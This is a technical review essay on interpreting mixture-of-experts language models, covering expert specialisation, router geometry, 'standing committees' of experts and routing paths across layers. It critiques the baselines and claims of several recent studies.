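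In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, and the others contribute nothing, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This is roughly what unrelated prompts should produce, since balanced routing would leave out an arbitrary expert on 87.5% of tokens. The descriptions therefore predict routing.

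*The Expert Strikes Back* presents this as causal evidence without removing an expert to see whether the prediction changes. The measure also leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

The researchers also tested how narrowly experts specialise by dividing the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured how far the tokens each expert favours differ from the average for its layer. The bracket expert scored 0.049 with ten clusters and 0.349 with 5,000. In late layers, experts generally scored much higher with 5,000 clusters, which the researchers take as evidence that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects.

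Part of this increase is expected regardless of what the experts do. Suppose a layer favours opening and closing brackets equally often, and one expert favours only closing ones. If both kinds of bracket are in one cluster, the expert matches the layer and scores 0. If each kind has its own cluster, the expert scores 0.31. Apart from sampling noise, splitting clusters can raise such a score but can't lower it. The clusterings here aren't exact subdivisions of one another, but a comparison between resolutions still needs a baseline that accounts for this effect. The baseline the researchers subtracted corrects for small samples, not for this effect.

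### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about experts. Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. They compare the hypothesis that an expert's subjects are similar, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures (domain specialisation), with the hypothesis that they are unrelated (superposed specialisation).

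One proposed reason to expect a single expert to respond to unrelated subjects is that load balancing spreads a batch's few subjects over all the experts. This is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens and should cover many subjects, unless the balancing loss applies to smaller parts of a batch.

The other reason is that features interfere less when they are rarely active together. If an expert handled only medicine, several of its features would often be active on the same token and would need separate directions. Features for bruises and for electronic components rarely occur together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. However, related features may need some of the same computation, which would be a reason to keep them in one expert.

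To test the hypotheses, the researchers trained or obtained sparse autoencoders for the residual stream and looked for the features that best predict each expert's selection. They first defined an expert's margin as its router score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. Suppose k = 2, the expert scores 1.6, and the others score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The margin is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the expert runs as long as the margin is positive. The estimated contribution of feature f to the margin m is

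c_f = z_f · (d_f · ∇m)

where z_f is the feature's strength, d_f is its direction, and ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream. They averaged the positive contributions on tokens where the expert runs and subtracted the average on tokens where it doesn't. Each feature went to at most one expert.

Lasy and colleagues took each expert's top 20 features and had a language model describe them. They then used k-means clustering to group the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The features of an expert that specialized in a single domain should fall into 1 cluster, while assigning 20 features at random to 50 equal clusters would fill about 16.6. They conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but serve many unrelated subjects.

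The random baseline is lower if the clusters differ in size. Suppose ten clusters each hold 8% of the features and the other forty each hold 0.5%. Twenty random features would then fall into about 11.9 clusters, close to the observed numbers. Drawing random sets of 20 features from the actual clusters would give a better baseline for judging the experts' coherence.

The prediction of 1 for a single domain is also too strict, because a broad domain such as code could cover several of the 50 clusters, for example Python, file paths and web pages. The count doesn't reflect that neighbouring clusters are more alike than distant ones.

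Assigning each feature to only one expert could raise the count further. gpt-oss-20b runs four experts on every token, so a feature for Python may support several of them. If the code features are divided among those experts, features for other subjects fill the rest of each expert's top 20. The features also come from an autoencoder, and one that splits a subject into many narrow features, or misses it entirely, would give a different count.

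Lasy and colleagues also report that predicting routing takes many features. When they kept only the strongest feature on each token, the average F1 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b was 0.19, compared with 0.73 for 128 features. This is weaker evidence that an expert responds to unrelated subjects, since it could depend on many features of the same subject.

### Scoring descriptions of routing

Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, turns an expert's top 45 features into one description. For each feature, it gives a language model text where the feature is active, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and formulas, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

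To score a description, another language model used it to predict whether the expert ran in 100 passages, of which 15 were positive.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Strongest outputs, as in *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The numbers are average F1 scores. For the 100 tokens, the researchers used a simple lookup instead of a written description. Always answering yes would score 0.26.

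RouterInterp clearly outperforms the token lists but leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so about half of the positive predictions were wrong. When a language model wrote descriptions from ordinary passages sent to each expert, without autoencoder features, they scored 0.42. The features therefore account for only part of the gain over token lists, from 0.30 to 0.49.

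Two people each judged 150 passages to check the automated scorer. They agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the scorer 86% of the time.

The labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back* scored much lower in Lasy and colleagues' test than in its original one. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, its descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because the original test used an expert's strongest examples, made half of them positive, and accepted a looser match. Their test used ordinary passages and required the context to match too. The lower scores suggest that a sentence can describe an expert's strongest outputs without covering most of the tokens the expert processes.

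RouterInterp's descriptions can be long, which helps them cover more cases. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description but only about 0.03 to the score. A list of unrelated triggers can predict routing fairly well without showing that the expert has a function we can state briefly.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. An expert could contain one neuron that responds only to injuries and another that responds only to electronic components, while the expert as a whole responds to both subjects. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about the toy mixture-of-experts models: an expert can represent each feature cleanly even if the router sends it unrelated features.

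The tokens an expert receives can also differ from the tokens its output favours, so a description of one may not fit the other. The OLMoE bracket expert receives tokens almost as varied as the layer's average, with a specialisation score of at most 0.065, but the tokens it favours score up to 0.349. Another expert, which receives mostly fragments of Asian and African names, shows the opposite pattern, with scores of up to 0.186 for the tokens it receives and 0.130 for those it favours.

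Zhuo and colleagues measure a third quantity, each expert's share of the features in the layer's output. If an autoencoder feature reads direction w from this output, the feature's activation is

f = Σ_j g_j (w · u_j) + b

where u_j is the output of expert j and b is a constant. If one expert contributes 3 to a feature and two others contribute 1 each, their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The researchers ignored negative contributions and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They say that an expert dominates a feature if its share, after normalisation over all experts, is at least 20%.

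Researchers trained autoencoders with about a million features on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and another 23% had two. Most pairs of experts shared almost no dominated features. A language model described samples of the features each expert dominated, and for most experts the descriptions had a few recurring themes. One expert's features mostly concerned Java and Android, another's web pages, and another's geography and weather.

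These results suggest more coherence than RouterInterp does, but an expert can dominate a feature without being monosemantic. The average expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,000 features. Word clouds illustrate the themes, but they enlarge frequent words and make isolated, unrelated features easy to miss. A feature active on only a few tokens would also have a dominant expert almost automatically, because only eight experts run on each token.

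| Study | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *The Expert Strikes Back*, probes | whether a few neurons identify a concept | many more attempts on experts, and smaller test sets |
| *The Expert Strikes Back*, descriptions | what an expert writes when most active | omits ordinary activity |
| Lasy and colleagues | which features lead the router to select an expert | cluster count lacks a matched baseline |
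| Zhuo and colleagues | which output features an expert mainly produces | themes can hide unrelated features |

The studies also used only partly overlapping sets of models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts may really be narrower. A direct test would be to describe the same experts with all three methods, then score every description on both the strongest examples and ordinary ones.

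Lasy and colleagues argue that pruning and ablation results show that an expert takes part in a task, but do not show that it does nothing else. An expert that often runs on Spanish could still run mostly on other text. They are responding to results that look like evidence for domain experts. Some work removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, and other work switched safety refusals on or off through a small set of experts.

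*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses autoencoder features to measure how specialised experts are. Specialisation didn't rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text, so a high score isn't by itself a sign of a better model. The paper suggests there may be an optimal level of specialisation, but the trend alone can't establish this, because specialisation and performance could both change for other reasons.

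### Very many or very small experts

If experts serve several subjects because there are too few of them, adding experts should help. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet, a design with about 262,000 experts, as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. They also note that interpretable routing may need more experts than is optimal for a given computing budget. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* describes a project that builds on Monet and aims to make a model out of many small experts that work like autoencoder features, so that nobody has to extract the features afterwards. The post calls the project a bet and doesn't report results.

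The smallest possible expert reads one direction and writes one direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models with eight layers of 1,024 such experts. The output of each is

g · σ(w_in · x) · w_out

where g is the gate and σ is an activation function. They call these experts "monosemantic by construction". But each is an ordinary neuron with a router that decides whether it runs, and neurons are often polysemantic.

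Their own inspection doesn't support the phrase either. For each of the 8,192 experts, they examined the ten words that its output direction most strongly promotes. They found that 65% of the experts were moderately polysemantic and about 15% were clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Another 8% seemed to turn one kind of input into another kind of output, and 12% mostly handled very common tokens and artefacts of the text format.

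The interventions give better evidence that some of the labels are right. Replacing the output direction of an expert for places reduced the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. On the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

In other tests, blocking an expert for time words reduced the probability of those words by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. A random expert is a weak control because the models run about 12 of 1,024 experts per layer on each token, so a random one would almost never have run anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, because those experts rarely ran on the test prompts.

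The largest effects came from steering, in which Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the router's input towards the routing vector of a chosen expert. Steering towards the expert for time words typically made such words about four times as likely. But the shift can change which other experts in the layer run, so we can't attribute the whole effect to one expert.

These models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on a single collection of Wikipedia articles, so larger models may behave differently. In these models, though, training doesn't usually give an expert a single clear meaning, even when the expert has one input direction and one output direction and runs on about 1% of tokens.

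## Routing geometry, groups and sequences of experts

Single experts seldom have one clear meaning, so some researchers have looked for structure in routing at other levels. Studies from 2026 examine the geometry of the router's input vectors, groups of experts that are active regardless of the subject, and the sequence of experts that a token passes through from layer to layer.

### Similar inputs get similar scores

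A router multiplies its input vector by a matrix P to get its scores. If h_i and h_j are the inputs for two tokens, then

‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h_i − h_j‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. Two similar inputs must therefore get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which the inputs vary most. They infer that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its representations, not from the routing mechanism. On this view, an expert receives mostly maths because tokens in maths texts have similar vectors.

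In the middle layers of five models, tokens with close inputs had close routing scores, while tokens with distant inputs had scores that were sometimes close and sometimes far apart. Passages of web text and maths with similar average vectors also used similar experts, and pairs drawn from different collections tended to have less similar vectors. This gives a simple explanation of why some model reports describe experts that favour a domain.

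The inequality shows only that similar inputs are sufficient to explain similar expert use, though the abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient". Suppose a router scores two experts with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The inputs (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, yet the router gives both a score of 1 for the first expert and 0 for the second.

Two tokens with similar router scores can still be sent to different experts, because a small change can reverse a near-tie. If the tokens' scores differ by a distance ε, they are guaranteed to select the same experts only if the gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the next one exceeds √2·ε. In one test, researchers kept only the 1,200 of 2,048 directions in which the inputs varied most. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed on more than 40% of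 tokens.

### What load balancing does to shared directions

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also show that load balancing discourages the router from using what all tokens have in common. Suppose every input has the form μ + ξ_i, where μ is common to all tokens and the ξ_i average to zero. If μ raises one expert's score more than the others', that expert has an advantage on every token, and the load-balancing loss rises. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the average routing probabilities depend on μ alone. The loss is then lowest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, which does not change which experts are selected.

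This could explain why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation. Whatever marks a token as belonging to the batch's main subject is part of μ, so the loss makes the router less sensitive to it.

The evidence from trained models fits the derivation but doesn't isolate the cause. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the tokens of a passage become more alike in deeper layers, and the router suppresses the direction they share. Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without such a loss, shows no suppression. But it was also trained with a different optimizer, and its tokens don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

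### Whether this counts against specialised experts

The inequality describes which tokens reach an expert, not what the expert does with them. A neuron also starts from a weighted sum of its input, so similar inputs produce similar sums, but it can still specialise. An expert can have a narrow function without narrow inputs, as the bracket-closing expert in *The Expert Strikes Back* does.

Specialisation is also hard to attribute to the representation alone, because the representation, the router and the experts train together. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so it tends to specialise in similar vectors if the router sends it those. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) trained a model whose routers kept their random starting weights. A random linear router also gives similar scores to similar inputs, but the model did worse, with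 a perplexity of 16.14 compared with 12.91 for the same design with trained routers. Performance therefore depends a good deal on which differences between inputs affect the router's scores.

The argument is better read as an account of where specialisation comes from. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call specialisation crucial to performance, because without it the experts would duplicate one another. But they object to the expectation that its patterns will match human categories, and they offer three tests in support.

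One study took solutions to 30 competition maths questions from many reasoning models and compared the experts used on each. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. It measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same question from different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different questions from one model, so the wording of a solution seems to affect routing as much as the question does. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a layer used all its experts equally, each set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%.

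In the second test, pairs of prompts that differed in concept, style or language activated nearly the same experts in the model Ling-mini. Once the model began to answer, only some pairs diverged sharply, and the prompts didn't predict which ones would.

The last test found that a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers had little effect on how well the model predicted prompts but did substantial damage on answers. The researchers suspect that the late layers were preparing the stock phrases this model uses to begin its reasoning. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and a model without such reasoning didn't show a comparable one. An expert's activation can therefore look unrelated to subject in one part of a text even if the expert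 matters in another.

### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts dominates routing in every subject. They call it the Standing Committee and identify it separately in each layer:

1. For each subject area, they average the weight the router gives each expert and rank the experts by it.
2. They keep the experts that rank in the top k, with the model's own k, in more than 80% of the areas.
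3. For each remaining expert, they compute its average rank and how much that rank varies between areas.
4. The committee consists of the experts that no other candidate beats on both measures.

They applied this to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas. The last two columns of the table summarise their results for every layer.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
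|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 14.5% to 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 20.4% to 70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 14.2% to 67.0% | 5 of 48 |

According to the abstract, the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but this holds in only 15 of the 90 layers. Some of the smaller shares of routing mass are also close to what any selected expert would get. In a model that runs eight experts with equal weights, each gets 12.5%, so a one-member committee with 14.2% is an expert that runs almost every time without dominating the others.

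The committees have between one and five members, partly because of how they are defined. With nine areas and eight places in each, at most nine experts can rank in the top eight in eight or more areas, and the last step usually removes some of them.

The overlap between areas is better evidence. In all three models, the top-k sets for two areas shared on average about 87% of their combined members. But these sets come only from the routing at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end the same way, for instance with "Answer:", the router receives similar vectors at that position whatever the subject. The inequality would then predict similar experts there, even if those used for the earlier tokens were quite different.

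Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, which has no fixed ending. They again found small committees, with shares of 12% to 66% in the 14 layers they report. But only eight of the 28 places on these committees went to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Some experts seem to be widely used, but most members of a committee belong to it only for a particular kind of text.

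The researchers also removed the exam committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. When they removed it from any of the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing other experts. Experts with large weights should matter more than most, so the right comparison is with experts that have similar weights on these questions but aren't on the committee.

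Experts can still specialise alongside a committee of this kind. In most layers, more than half of the routing weight goes to experts outside the committee, and Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that those experts handle subject-specific knowledge. In their examples, committee members respond to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", so they may specialise too, in grammar and the framing of questions.

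### The part of the input that the router reads

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree with Lasy and colleagues that individual experts respond to unrelated things, but propose that the sequence of experts a token visits has a single meaning.

They first split the router's input h into two perpendicular parts. The visible part is the projection of h onto the space spanned by the router's rows, and the blind part is the remainder. With the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the input (2, 1, 5) splits into (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Changing the blind part can't change any of the router's scores in that layer, although the selected experts still receive it. The visible part has at most one dimension per expert, so at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

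The split is ambiguous because adding the same vector to every router row changes the space the rows span but not which experts are selected. If we add (0, 0, 1) to both rows in the example, the visible part becomes about (2.67, 1.67, 4.33). Subtracting the average row from every row before making the split would remove this ambiguity. The correction involves only one direction, but it could be important, because load balancing favours a router whose rows all have the same component along the direction common to all tokens.

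Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict the top-scoring expert from each part of the input.

| Input to the classifier | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65% to 75% |

They conclude that the signal controlling routing changes from layer to layer, while the blind part carries content forward and helps produce the next signal. Language, token identity and position were easier to read from the blind part, especially in the middle layers.

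The blind part's size could explain much of this. In gpt-oss-20b, it has about 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so a classifier has far more inputs. The researchers also found that the blind part is more similar between neighbouring layers than the visible part, but we would expect this even if the input were the same at both layers. With two randomly oriented routers and a typical fixed input, the visible parts would have a cosine similarity of about 32/2,880, or 0.01, and the blind parts about 0.99. For both results, it would be fairer to compare the visible part with a random slice of the input that has the same number of dimensions.

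### Paths through the layers

To test whether paths have a single meaning, Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. "Overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea, and "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat) shared another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

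Ternovtsii and Bilak report something similar in their much smaller models. In the layers they list, the set of experts used for "bank" in the river sense and the set used for the financial sense had only 14% to 33% of their combined members in common. They don't give the overlap for two sentences about rivers, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to meaning.

Paths quickly become very specific as layers are added. With N experts per layer and one recorded choice in each of L layers, there are N^L possible paths. For 32 experts, that is 1,024 paths after two layers, about 34 million after five and 3.5 × 10¹³ after nine. From the fifth layer on, there are more possible paths than tokens in the sample.

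Gu and colleagues counted the paths that tokens take through a model with 24 layers of 16 experts each, which has about 10²⁹ possible paths. Their 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths. At most 0.92 million of these paths can have more than one token, so at least 85% have exactly one.

Routing choices in neighbouring layers are correlated, which slows the growth in the number of paths. Gu and colleagues matched up the experts of neighbouring layers and found that 62% of tokens went from an expert to its match in the next layer. At that rate, each new layer multiplies the effective number of paths by at most about 5.4 instead of 16. Even so, 24 layers would allow about 10¹⁸ paths, far more than any sample could cover.

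### Whether narrow paths look coherent by default

Small groups can look coherent by chance. Suppose an expert receives medical and sports tokens equally often, and later layers split them at random. All the tokens in a group of ten would share a subject only 0.2% of the time, compared with half the time for a group of two and always for a group of one. Adding layers to a path makes the groups smaller, so they look more coherent even if the added layers contribute nothing.

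This doesn't explain Ye and colleagues' best examples, whose groups contain several different words with related meanings. They also compared the visible part, the blind part and the whole input more systematically. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using one of the three, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. An automated judge found at least 95% of the sampled groups interpretable in all three cases, but the groups differed in variety. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the clusters were based on the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole input.

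The judge accepted nearly all the groups of every kind, so this comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim that the visible clusters are "substantially more monosemantic". It does show that the visible part groups different words together, while the other groups mostly repeat one word. Grouping different words is a more interesting kind of coherence, but it might come from the small number of dimensions, since a coarser description of a token is more likely to match that of another word.

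Several controls would help, as long as the groups compared are of equal size.

| Control | If it gives equally coherent and varied groups |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the expert choices among tokens within each layer | small groups are enough |
| Cluster a random slice of the input as wide as the visible part | the number of dimensions matters, not the router |
| Divide the tokens of a single layer into equally small groups | following tokens across layers adds nothing |
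| Record paths with random routers applied to the same inputs | trained routing adds nothing to the model's representations |

Random routers would be the most informative baseline. Any linear router tends to send similar vectors to the same expert, so a sequence of random routers should also produce somewhat coherent paths. Only the additional coherence from trained routers would be evidence that the paths themselves are meaningful.

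Full paths also retain more about the wording than the results for middle layers suggest. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) identified the exact token 63.1% of the time from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for it. They used all four selected experts in all 24 layers, including the early and late ones, where routing depends more on the token itself, so their result is consistent with that of Ye and colleagues. So a long enough path may have a single meaning simply because it identifies a single word.

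Another result from Gu and colleagues suggests that a model may not need such fine distinctions. They trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, and restricted it early in training to its 500 most common paths. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 48.86%, compared with 48.71% without the restriction. With only ten paths, accuracy fell to 46.22%. If 500 paths are enough, the average path handles 0.2% of all tokens, a much smaller share than a typical expert handles, but one that could still include several unrelated subjects.

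A path also isn't a separate part of the network, because each expert lies on about 10¹² possible paths through the nine layers of gpt-oss-20b, and a path of top-scoring experts leaves out the three others that run in each layer. A shared path shows that the model treats two tokens alike, but not what the experts along it compute. To test whether the path itself matters, researchers could move a token onto another path without changing the blind part of its input, then check whether the model treats it as having the other path's meaning. Ye and colleagues suggest such interventions but haven't carried them out.
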